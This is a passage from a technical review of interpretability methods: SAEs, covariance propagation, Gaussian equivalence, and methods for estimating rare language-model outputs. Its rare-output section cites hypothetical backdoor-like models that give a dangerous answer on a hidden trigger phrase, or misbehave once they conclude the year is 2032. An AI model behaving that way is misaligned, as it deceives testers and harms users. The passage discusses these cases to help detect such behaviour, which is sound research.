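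When all features had the same firing rate, 0.00625, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to identify the features, so the other designs failed because of how they were built or trained. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it fixes the number of active latents on every input, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

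They then spread the firing rates evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 0.06 down to 0.000003. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

The $pa^2$ rule explains why TopK could miss so many features. With these firing rates, the most frequent 8 percent of features contribute about 55 percent of the total $pa^2$, and the most frequent 43 percent contribute about 98.6 percent. The other 57 percent, each active on fewer than about one token in 1,100, contribute only 1.4 percent, so an SAE could miss all of them with almost no effect on its explained variance.

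The test may be harder than the real problem in one respect, because 100 dimensions is very few. By the previous section's formula, the excess kurtosis along a feature in the version with equal firing rates is about 0.29. With 2,304 dimensions, and still 32 features per dimension and 20 active at a time, it would be about 3.5, so each feature would stand out much more. However, the features in this test were independent, unlike real ones. On SynthSAEBench, which has 768 dimensions and correlated features, TopK again did best. With 100 active latents, its average cosine similarity between a true feature and the closest latent was 0.83, compared with 0.38 to 0.50 for the other designs.

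### SAEs with random dictionaries

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues checked these measures by training SAEs with some parts held at random values. If the measures detect real features, a fully trained SAE should score much better than these partly random ones.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 160 active at a time. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing some latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

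| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Dictionary kept near random starting directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Dictionary fixed, uniformly random | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Dictionary fixed, drawn from the activation covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder, trained dictionary | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

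The dictionary drawn from the covariance is the most relevant control for second moments. Korznikov and colleagues sampled its directions from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations, so the directions contain no higher-order information, although the encoder still learned from the activations. This SAE had nearly the same probing accuracy as the fully trained one, but the gap was wider at layer 19 (0.730 against 0.806) and in Llama-3-8B (0.689 against 0.766). Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

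The SAE whose dictionary stayed near its random start also did well on interpretability. A language model described each latent, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate the latent. Its predictions were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the fully trained SAE. However, the restriction was loose, because each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. That allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a feature at right angles to the start. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only 0.02 with that feature, so these dictionaries could learn a lot. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of up to about 0.31, the probing accuracy was 0.637 and the editing score was 0.681.

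Korznikov and colleagues describe the random versions as matching fully trained SAEs, which is too strong for some of their results. Across both models and two SAE designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per version, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons is weak evidence that the versions perform equally well. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

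### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model rather than the SAE. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, some saved before any training and others given random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding in trained models with fresh random noise, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation.

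They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model describe them and predict where they would fire. The prediction scores were often similar for random and trained networks, especially in the larger models, and near chance for the noise control. Measures of reconstruction quality were also often similar for random and trained networks.

Random networks can produce sparse activations because text is already sparse. Most words are rare, and each has its own embedding. If an activation is $\sum_i f_i d_i$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $\sum_i f_i\,(W d_i)$, which has the same sparse coefficients $f_i$ along new directions $W d_i$. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks with a ReLU seemed to make their inputs sparser, even when the inputs were Gaussian. They did not determine which effect mattered more in the language models.

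The average scores did not reflect a difference between the latents of random and trained networks. In random networks, a latent usually fired on one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, whereas in trained networks, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Some of these later latents had consistent descriptions that covered many different words.

Defenders of SAEs emphasized this difference. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant argued that single-token latents inflate the scores because they are the easiest to describe, and noted that the examples from random networks in the paper's appendix were all of this kind. The participant also quoted an earlier control, which Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. It too produced many single-token features, but the researchers could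 not make much sense of the others and concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. Heap and colleagues agree that SAEs can capture more in trained networks, and claim only that average scores do not prove it.

The same doubt applies to ICA. A component that responds only to the token "after" has very high kurtosis, but a random network could produce it too. Components that depend on several tokens of context are more likely to reflect something the model learned, although their kurtosis tends to be lower.

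### Structure that the network does not use

Some critics expect SAEs to learn features of the data instead of features of the model. Their argument applies to any method that examines one layer's activations in isolation, including PCA and ICA. Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but its computations don't use the relationship between the two numbers. The curve will still be present in the activations, and a good statistical method may find it.

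A method can also divide up real information differently from the network. Suppose a layer represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE can use one latent for each combination, such as "red square", so that only one latent is active at a time. With separate latents for colour and shape, two would be active. If colour and shape are independent, ICA would recover them as two directions, because it assumes independence. Both methods use more than second moments, but they can give different answers for the same activations, and we can't tell from the activations alone which answer matches the network.

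Whether sparsity favours separate or combined latents depends on how many features are active. If two groups each had three features active at a time, separate latents would need six active entries, while latents for every pair of features across the groups would need nine, so sparsity would favour separate latents. Later layers might use either form.

Activation statistics also may not show which directions matter to later layers. For example, a layer could approximate $x^2$ by adding the outputs of ten ReLU units with different weights. Later layers would read only the direction that holds this sum, but the activations would also vary along other directions as $x$ changes.

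Researchers who favour activation-based methods reply that a different division can still be useful. Someone who finds latents for "red square" and "red circle" has learned that the model represents colour and shape, and can study how both latents affect later layers. Researchers can also change the activation along a direction and check whether the output changes as expected. This test can reveal that the network ignores a direction, but a direction close to the one the network uses may also pass.

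The critics answer that if researchers need later layers to identify the features, they should use information from those layers from the start. The Local Interaction Basis did this by combining activations with gradients. Transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input using sparse latents, also draw on more than one set of activations, but they can still pick up structure that the network does not use. If a layer only rotates the curve in the first example, a transcoder could divide the curve into sparse segments and predict the rotated version accurately, even though the network never uses those segments.

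## The case that second moments describe ordinary computation

We can predict a good deal about a network without knowing its features. Its average output may depend on so many small contributions that only their mean and covariance matter. Mathematicians have proved versions of this for wide networks with random weights. The evidence for trained networks is more mixed, and much of it comes from small models or early in training.

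### Carrying a covariance through a ReLU layer

Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ and applies a ReLU to each entry of the result, $z = Wx$. If $x$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then $z$ has mean $W\mu$ and covariance $W\Sigma W^\top$, whatever the distribution of $x$. The ReLU has no such rule, because its average output depends on the whole distribution of $z$. Covariance propagation avoids this problem by treating $z$ as Gaussian.

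Let $\nu_i$ and $s_i$ be the mean and standard deviation of $z_i$, and let $t_i = \nu_i/s_i$. Write $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $t$, and $\varphi(t)$ for its density at $t$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{ReLU}(z_i)] = \nu_i\,\Phi(t_i) + s_i\,\varphi(t_i),$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{ReLU}(z_i)^2] = (\nu_i^2 + s_i^2)\,\Phi(t_i) + \nu_i s_i\,\varphi(t_i),$$

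$$\operatorname{Cov}[\operatorname{ReLU}(z_i), \operatorname{ReLU}(z_j)] \approx \Phi(t_i)\,\Phi(t_j)\,\operatorname{Cov}[z_i, z_j] \quad (i \neq j).$$

The formulas for the mean and the mean square are exact for Gaussian $z$. The covariance formula keeps only the first term of a series in powers of $\operatorname{Cov}[z_i, z_j]$. Its factor $\Phi(t_i)$ is the probability that $z_i$ is positive and therefore passes through the ReLU.

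If $z_i$ is a standard Gaussian variable, the ReLU's output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. For two such variables with correlation 0.1, the formula gives a covariance of 0.0250 after the ReLU, compared with a true value of 0.0258. At a correlation of 0.5, it gives 0.125, compared with 0.145. For a variable paired with itself, the formula would give 0.25 instead of 0.341, so the method calculates variances separately. When Wu and colleagues left out this step and a similar adjustment for odd orders, the error of their estimates no longer shrank as networks became wider.

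A Gaussian assumption is reasonable for a ReLU network with random weights, even though many outputs of each layer are exactly zero. Each entry of the next layer's $z$ is a weighted sum of $n$ of these outputs, where $n$ is the width of the network. The central limit theorem makes this sum nearly Gaussian, just as it does for projections of superposed features. Wu and colleagues proved, for polynomial activation functions, that the fourth cumulant of a single entry typically shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The covariance between two different entries is typically of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.06 at width 256. At a correlation of 0.06, the approximate covariance formula is off by about 2 percent.

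### Averages without sampling

Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) extended covariance propagation by tracking cumulants up to a chosen order $K$, where $K = 2$ gives covariance propagation. Their algorithm uses the weights of one particular random network to estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs, without running any inputs through it. The usual method averages the network's outputs on $N$ random inputs, which gives a mean squared error proportional to $1/N$.

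For networks of fixed depth, they proved that the error of their estimate falls in proportion to $n^{-K}$. When the required error is small enough, their fastest version needs about $1/n$ as much computation as sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU networks and gave similar results with two other common activation functions.

At width 256, the fastest versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. Their error seems to grow in proportion to $L^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, while sampling error doesn't grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants could even make the estimate worse. These comparisons are based on arithmetic operations; in running time, the unoptimised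 code still beat sampling in networks with two hidden layers, but its advantage was generally smaller.

The method's advantage over sampling was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a threshold that gives 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. With $K = 3$ and about as much computation as 5,695 samples, their method estimated probabilities of around 2 in a million with a relative error below 30 percent. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,695. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than that.

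But second moments alone did not achieve this. One of the alternatives estimated the mean and variance of the threshold's input from samples and assumed a Gaussian distribution. It did worse than a version that also estimated the third cumulant, and Wu and colleagues concluded that most of its error came from ignoring cumulants beyond the second. Small departures from a Gaussian affect tail probabilities far more than average outputs. A skewness of 0.1 raises the probability of exceeding the mean by three standard deviations from about 0.13 to 0.19 percent, but barely changes the average output of a ReLU whose input is centred on zero.

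### Gaussian equivalence

A related theory concerns what random-feature models, with their untrained first layer, can learn. (A "feature" here is just the output of a hidden unit.) The input $g$ has $d$ independent standard Gaussian entries, and the hidden layer computes $h(F^\top g)$, where $F$ is a random matrix and $h$ is a non-linear function applied to each entry. The Gaussian equivalence principle replaces this hidden layer with

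$$c_0 \mathbf{1} + c_1 F^\top g + c_2\, \zeta ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $\zeta$ is independent Gaussian noise. For a standard Gaussian variable $u$, the constants are $c_0 = \mathbb{E}[h(u)]$, $c_1 = \mathbb{E}[u\,h(u)]$ and $c_2^2 = \mathbb{E}[h(u)^2] - c_0^2 - c_1^2$. For a ReLU they are about 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30.

The replacement has nearly the same mean and covariance as the real hidden layer. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved that the two also give the same training and test errors in the limit where the numbers of inputs, hidden units and training examples grow in fixed proportion. In simulations with 200 inputs and 600 examples, the errors were already very close.

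The equivalence replaces the features with a linear function of the input plus noise, so in this regime a random-feature model can learn only the linear part of a relationship. This fits Székely and colleagues' finding that random-feature models needed about $m^2$ samples to detect even a spike in the covariance.

Hu and Lu's theorem requires Gaussian inputs, a target that depends on one direction of the input, a smooth convex loss, and an odd activation function $h$. The last condition excludes ReLU, although their simulations suggest that the result holds for it too. The theorem also requires the first-layer weights $F$ to be random and independent of the data. This is the most restrictive condition for the present question, because training the first layer makes its weights depend on the data. *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression* (2023)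 cites extensions to several random layers, but those layers are also untrained.

The equivalence can fail even with random weights. Wen, Hu and colleagues (*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, 2025) studied models in which the numbers of hidden units and training examples both grow in proportion to $d^2$. They compared two targets for which the Gaussian replacement predicts the same errors. The prediction was right for a random polynomial of all the inputs, but wrong for a target that depended on a single direction of the input whenever either the training loss or the test loss was not squared error.

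The prediction fails because the trained model's output contains a non-Gaussian function of the position along that single direction, such as its square. Wen and colleagues corrected the predictions by adding a few non-Gaussian components to the Gaussian replacement. They also cite numerical studies in which Gaussian replacements accurately predicted the errors of simple models built on trained networks and real data. Those studies are good evidence that second moments can predict average performance outside the random case, but they tested predictors fitted on top of a network, not the network's own later layers.

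### What networks learn first

Networks may learn low-order statistics first. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on real images and tested them throughout training on artificial ones, some of them drawn from Gaussian distributions with the same mean and covariance as each class. Early in training, the classifiers assigned these Gaussian images to the matching class far more often than chance, even though the ones based on CIFAR-10 classes look nothing like aeroplanes or cats.

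Belrose and colleagues also edited real images so that those from one class had the mean and covariance of another. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of classifier assigned over 40 percent of the edited images to that other class, where random guessing would give 10 percent. As training continued, the classifiers relied much less on low-order statistics, and their accuracy on the artificial images often fell below chance. Accuracy fell very little on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, probably because the first two moments are enough to produce recognisable digits.

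For text, Belrose and colleagues proved that the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens correspond to the first and second moments of the token embeddings. They tested Pythia language models on sequences generated from these frequencies alone. The loss on these sequences fell for the first 64 to 256 training steps, rose until about step 1,024, and later fell again. By then, the largest model had learned to pick up a sequence's pattern from its earlier tokens, and its predictions improved as the sequence went on, so the later fall was probably not a return to low-order statistics.

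Later experiments found a similar order of learning in other settings. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) separates images into amplitudes, which determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and phases, which carry the higher-order correlations. Its networks learned to use amplitudes before phases. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same bias towards pairwise statistics in networks that learn to generate images by removing noise.

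*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, suggests that networks may learn frequent patterns first, and that low-order statistics tend to describe those patterns. The order of learning therefore doesn't prove that networks are biased toward low-order statistics as such. If frequency determines the order, a network would learn a frequent higher-order pattern before a rare pairwise one. The $pa^2$ rule also supports this explanation, since training on an average loss gives frequent patterns more weight.

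There is also evidence that image classifiers need higher-order statistics. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that non-Gaussian correlations among three or more pixels carry the information that distinguishes kinds of objects. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) describes training networks on images edited so that every class had the same mean and covariance. In some cases the networks still learned to tell the classes apart after many passes through the data. They did this by using higher-order statistics, some of which the editing may have introduced.

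Rare data can also shape common abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes experiments on artificial sequences in which transformers learned to use examples in their prompt only if the training data included a long tail of rare classes and the classes appeared in bursts.

All of these experiments concern the statistics of the training data, not those of a network's internal activations. The image experiments also used a separate mean and covariance for each class. Together these contain much more information than a single covariance over all the data, just as a covariance computed only on Welsh text can reveal a feature that the overall covariance hides.

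### Replacing a layer with a polynomial

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, asked how well a simple function can stand in for a trained layer. They assumed Gaussian inputs because, among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds the least further information. Take a block that computes $W_2\operatorname{ReLU}(W_1 x)$, leaving out constant terms. Under the Gaussian assumption, the linear function with the smallest average squared error has the slope

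$$W_2 \operatorname{diag}\big(\Phi(t_1), \Phi(t_2), \dots\big)\, W_1 ,$$

where $t_i$ is again the mean of hidden unit $i$'s input divided by its standard deviation. The approximation replaces each ReLU with multiplication by the probability that it is active, plus a constant.

A quadratic approximation can also include products of pairs of inputs. If it fits well, second moments predict the layer's average output even when the inputs are not Gaussian, because for any distribution

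$$\mathbb{E}[x^\top B x] = \operatorname{tr}(B\Sigma) + \mu^\top B \mu .$$

This would hold for superposed sparse features too, but only for one layer. The covariance of the quadratic layer's output depends on the fourth moments of its input, so the next layer's average would too.

Belrose and Rigg tested the approximations on a network with one hidden layer that they trained on MNIST. They drew the test inputs from a mixture of Gaussians, one for each digit, with that digit's mean and covariance. At the end of training, the quadratic approximation explained over 95 percent of the variance in the network's outputs. The linear approximation was good at first, but its error began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000. The quadratic approximation's error barely changed over the same period.

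The linear approximation also identified directions that the real network used. Belrose and Rigg removed the approximation's ten most important input directions from the 784-dimensional test images. The network's accuracy fell nearly to chance, although people could still read the digits. Removing only four brought accuracy below 50 percent.

MNIST is close to a best case, because a mixture of Gaussians can produce digits that people find hard to tell from real ones. The 95 percent figure also measures fit on Gaussian inputs, not on real images. Scaling to larger networks is also difficult in practice. Even for MNIST, a quadratic function has 307,720 squares and products of inputs, and their covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg therefore started from the formula for uncorrelated inputs, then trained the quadratic approximation on samples. They suggest applying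 the method to the MLP blocks of transformers, but their experiments do not show how well it would fit there.

### Real directions and random ones with the same covariance

If covariance describes everything that matters about activations, a language model should respond similarly to real activations and to Gaussian ones with the same mean and covariance. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, an interim report from the interpretability group Apollo Research, Stefan tested this on GPT2-small. He changed the last token's activation near the start of the network and measured the effect on the predicted next token.

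He first moved activations in random directions. When he started from a real activation, GPT-2's predictions barely changed until he had rotated it by about 40 degrees. When he started from a Gaussian activation with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, the predictions began to change immediately. GPT-2 therefore responded differently to two groups of activations with the same second moments.

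In a second experiment, Stefan started only from real activations. Moving towards another real activation changed the predictions sooner than moving towards a matched Gaussian one. He took this as a sign that real activations differ from each other in only a few features, so a step between them concentrates its effect on those features.

He later doubted the second result. In a note added in September 2024, he wrote that further work with a colleague had found problems with the baseline, which might explain much of the difference. The choice of baseline matters because random directions drawn equally from the whole space had much less effect than random directions with the right covariance. A comparison with unmatched directions would therefore have made features seem responsible for an effect that comes largely from covariance.

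The result for starting points does not have this problem, but its meaning is disputed. A commenter pointed out that any network that behaves correctly on similar inputs should be stable around real activations, with or without superposition. Gaussian activations are unlike anything the network encountered in training, so it need not be stable around them. Stefan agreed that the experiment could not show whether the network used superposition. But the commenter's explanation is also a problem for the claim that second moments are sufficient, because it implies that real activations have properties that matched Gaussian ones lack.

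### Features that are active much of the time

Second moments give frequent features a lot of weight, so they would describe a network better if many of its important features were frequent. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* presents evidence that some are. The researchers started with an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and removed the directions covered by its dense latents, those active on more than 10 percent of tokens, from the model's activations. A new SAE trained on the result learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparser latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. The dense latents therefore seem to come from the activations and not from how the SAE was trained.

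Many of the dense latents form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE latent cannot be negative, so it takes two of them to represent a quantity that can be either positive or negative. The researchers identified several such quantities:

- Some latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- Others distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the" and "in".
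- A few near the end of the network affect how certain the model's predictions are. Removing one of them changed the entropy of the predictions much more than removing a random latent did.
- In the layer they examined most closely, 21 dense latents raise or lower the probabilities of large sets of next tokens, nearly all of which begin with the same letter.

Those 21 letter latents made up a fifth of the dense latents in that layer, so there were about 100 in total. The dense latents are under 1 percent of the SAE's 16,384 latents, but an average of at least ten are active on each token. A few frequent latents can therefore make up a noticeable part of the representation of ordinary text.

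These features are frequent, but they are not easy to find with PCA. One opposite pair lay close to the first principal component, with a cosine similarity above 0.75, but most other dense latents lay mostly outside even the top five components. The researchers explained fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and that others cover the right subspace along the wrong directions. Dense features often occur together, so sparsity does little to separate them. Covariance may describe this part of the representation well as a subspace, but neither PCA nor an SAE reliably identifies the individual features.

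### Averages, typical outputs and deleted directions

The case is strongest for average outputs. The theory is precise for wide random networks, and numerical studies of Gaussian equivalence suggest that it extends to the average error of some models built on trained networks. But ARC does not expect its current method to work on trained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of Wu and colleagues' results, says that specific higher-order deviations can become much more important after training. ARC suggests giving the algorithm extra information about which deviations to track and updating that information during training.

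Such a deviation could arise in a neuron that detects a rare feature. Suppose the earlier feature, with amplitude 10 and a firing rate of one in 100,000, sits in a Gaussian background of variance 1, and the neuron subtracts 5 from the activation along the feature's direction, then applies a ReLU. Its true average output is about 0.00005, nearly all of it from tokens where the feature is active. Covariance propagation gives about 0.00000005, roughly 900 times too small, and correcting for the third and fourth cumulants still leaves the estimate more than 200 times too small. Random weights are very unlikely to line up with a rare feature, but training can align them. The error would hardly affect an estimate of the network's average loss unless the neuron had very large effects when active.

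Second moments can also limit how much a deletion changes typical outputs. Suppose that moving an activation by a distance $r$ changes the output by at most $\ell r$, and that someone deletes directions with a total variance of $V$, setting them to their average values. The average squared change in the output is then at most $\ell^2 V$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the output changes by $c$ or more on at most a fraction

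$$\frac{\ell^2 V}{c^2}$$

of tokens. This holds for every distribution, including sparse features in superposition. If $\ell = 1$ and $V = 0.001$, at most one token in 1,000 can change by 1 or more. Deleting a direction that contains only the rare feature from the example satisfies this limit, since it affects just one token in 100,000, but it can change the output on that token by about 10.

The limit is useful only if $\ell$ is not too large, and the covariance of the activations does not determine $\ell$. Stefan's comparison of matched and unmatched random directions suggests that GPT-2 is less sensitive to directions with low variance, at least near real activations. Merullo and colleagues' K-FAC deletion experiment, which used gradients as well as activations, gives more direct evidence from a trained language model. After the deletion, the model's logical reasoning was almost unchanged,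 but its arithmetic and recall of facts got worse.

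## Estimating rare outputs from Gaussian approximations

Second moments can predict a network's average output well, but estimating tail probabilities accurately required the third cumulant, even in networks with random weights. The problem is harder for trained language models, and researchers have tested several methods for estimating how often these models produce a very rare output.

### Why rare outputs matter

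An output that is rare on test inputs may become common when the inputs change. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, which appears in one test prompt in a billion. Testers will almost certainly never see the answer, but an attacker who learns the phrase can get that answer every time.

In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake news articles from 2032, but the model might infer from inconsistencies that they are fake. Hilton suggests randomising the details that the testers can't predict, such as the president's name, so that a tiny fraction of the articles would be convincing. The testers would then need a method that could detect a small probability of bad behaviour across the whole set, without having to know which articles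 were convincing.

Rare outputs also matter when a model has many users. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that even rare behaviours will occur when people query models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-billion output appears about once a day.

### The task

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned this problem into a test with known answers. Given a model, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and a target token $t$, a method must estimate

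$$q = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[M(x) = t\big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the token with the largest logit. They used three small transformers with one, two and four layers, 512-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The eight input distributions included random hexadecimal text and English words in random order. Each token in an input was independent of the others.

To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could run the model only about $2^{16}$ (65,536) times. In a sample of that size, a token with probability $10^{-7}$ has less than a 1 percent chance of appearing.

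### Fitting a Gaussian to the logits

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simplest of their four methods. For each sampled input, it records the gap between the target's logit and the largest logit,

$$\Delta = z_t - \max_i z_i ,$$

which is zero when the model outputs the target and negative otherwise. GLD computes the mean and standard deviation of $\Delta$, then estimates $q$ as the probability that a Gaussian variable with the same mean and standard deviation is at least zero. In practice, Wu and Hilton used a slightly different formula, with constants fitted to the known probabilities.

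A rare feature can make this estimate far too low. Suppose $\Delta$ has a mean of −15 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so that zero is six standard deviations above the mean. The Gaussian estimate is then about $10^{-9}$. Now suppose that a feature active on one input in a million always makes the model output the target. The feature adds about 0.0002 to the variance of 6.25, which barely changes the estimate. But the true probability is about $10^{-6}$, roughly 1,000 times the estimate.

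Wu and Hilton also tried passing a covariance through the network layer by layer. Wu's thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), explains that this performed poorly because the real activations were highly non-Gaussian, especially when the inputs came from a small set.

### Recombining parts of real activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) grew out of these Gaussian models. Hilton recalls that a Gaussian fitted to the bulk of the logits did not capture their tails, and that most of the benefit came from splitting the distribution into two parts. QLD keeps the split and uses real samples for both parts:

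1. Collect $n$ activations from just before the final matrix, which turns them into logits, and whiten them.
2. Find the shortest vector in the whitened space that makes the model output the target, and let $d$ be its direction. If the activations were Gaussian, this vector would be the most likely activation to produce the target.
3. Split each whitened activation into a part $a$ along $d$ and a part $b$ at right angles to it.
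4. Combine every $a$ with every $b$ to make $n^2$ artificial activations. The estimate is the fraction of these that produce the target.

With 65,536 real activations, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones. For a given $b$, the values of $a$ that produce the target form a single interval, so QLD sorts the values of $a$ and counts how many fall inside it instead of checking each artificial activation individually.

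Suppose the target needs a value of $a$ found on one input in 10,000 and an equally rare value of $b$. If $a$ and $b$ are independent, both values occur together on one input in 100 million. The sample probably contains six or seven inputs with each value but none with both, and QLD creates the missing combinations. The gain from recombining is greatest when $a$ and $b$ contribute about equally, and there would be none if the target depended only on $a$.

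QLD therefore preserves the non-Gaussian shape of each part, but it needs the two parts to be independent, and whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Wu also tried replacing one part with a fitted Gaussian, which avoids estimates of zero when no artificial activation produces the target. Using the Gaussian did worse than using the real samples.

### Searching for inputs

The other two methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target more likely, then corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of an input and $r(x)$ is its new probability, each input that produces the target counts as $p(x)/r(x)$ instead of 1. Suppose the target appears exactly when the last word is a particular word with probability $10^{-7}$. If the new distribution chooses that word half the time, each hit counts as $2 \times 10^{-7}$, and the average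 over all samples is $10^{-7}$, the correct answer.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit. It then draws new inputs in which the tokens that raise the logit are more likely, and uses them to update the estimates. Because it changes each position independently, it can miss interactions between tokens, such as when the target becomes likely only if the last two tokens match.

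Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find such interactions because it takes a random walk through whole inputs. At each step, it picks a position, uses the gradient there to propose a new token, and accepts or rejects the change at random. The acceptance rule makes the walk visit each input in proportion to

$$p(x)\,e^{z_t(x)/T},$$

where $T$ controls how strongly the walk favours inputs with a high target logit.

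### The 2024 ranking

Wu and Hilton scored the methods with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability $q$ and an estimate $\hat q$, it is

$$\frac{q}{\hat q} - \ln\frac{q}{\hat q} - 1 .$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It would be infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton replaced every estimate $\hat q$ with $\alpha \hat q^{\,c} + \beta$ before scoring it, and chose the three constants to minimise the loss.

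Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, and QLD did better than GLD. Of the two importance sampling methods, ITGIS did better in smaller models and MHIS in larger ones. The Alignment Research Center's summary of the work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, describes GLD as barely better than using the best single constant for every token. In an online discussion, *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, one of the researchers behind the approach called the result negative for their agenda, because the method inspired by their ideas did worse than the baseline.

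### Uncorrelated parts can still be dependent

After whitening, the average of $ab$ equals the product of their averages, for every component of $b$. Independence requires the same rule to hold for any function of $a$ and any function of $b$, including their squares and whether each exceeds some large value. Zero correlation implies independence if the parts are jointly Gaussian, but not for most other distributions.

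For example, let $a$ and $b$ be single numbers that are each nonzero on one input in 10,000. When nonzero, each equals 100 or −100 with equal probability, and the two signs are independent. Each part has mean zero and variance 1, as whitening requires. Suppose the model outputs the target only when both parts equal 100. The answer depends on whether the parts are nonzero on the same inputs:

| When $a$ and $b$ are nonzero | Covariance | Average of $a^2b^2$ | True probability | QLD estimate |
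|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 0 | 1 | $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Always on the same inputs | 0 | 10,000 | $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Never on the same inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ |

QLD's estimate is right in the first case, 10,000 times too low in the second, and too high in the third. The estimates in the table are QLD's limits as the sample grows, so more data would not correct the errors. A fourth-order average distinguishes the three cases, which all have the same covariance. Under a Gaussian with that covariance, the probability of both parts reaching 100 would be about $10^{-4348}$.

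Sparse features can easily create such dependence. Suppose the activation is a sum of independent features, and one of them has a whitened direction that is neither parallel nor perpendicular to $d$. Whenever that feature fires, it changes both $a$ and $b$. A sparse feature's strength is not Gaussian, so by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem $a$ and $b$ cannot be independent. The dependence may often be weak, since a random direction in 512 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.04 with $d$. But the features most relevant to the target are likely to be better aligned with $d$.

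### The 2026 re-evaluation

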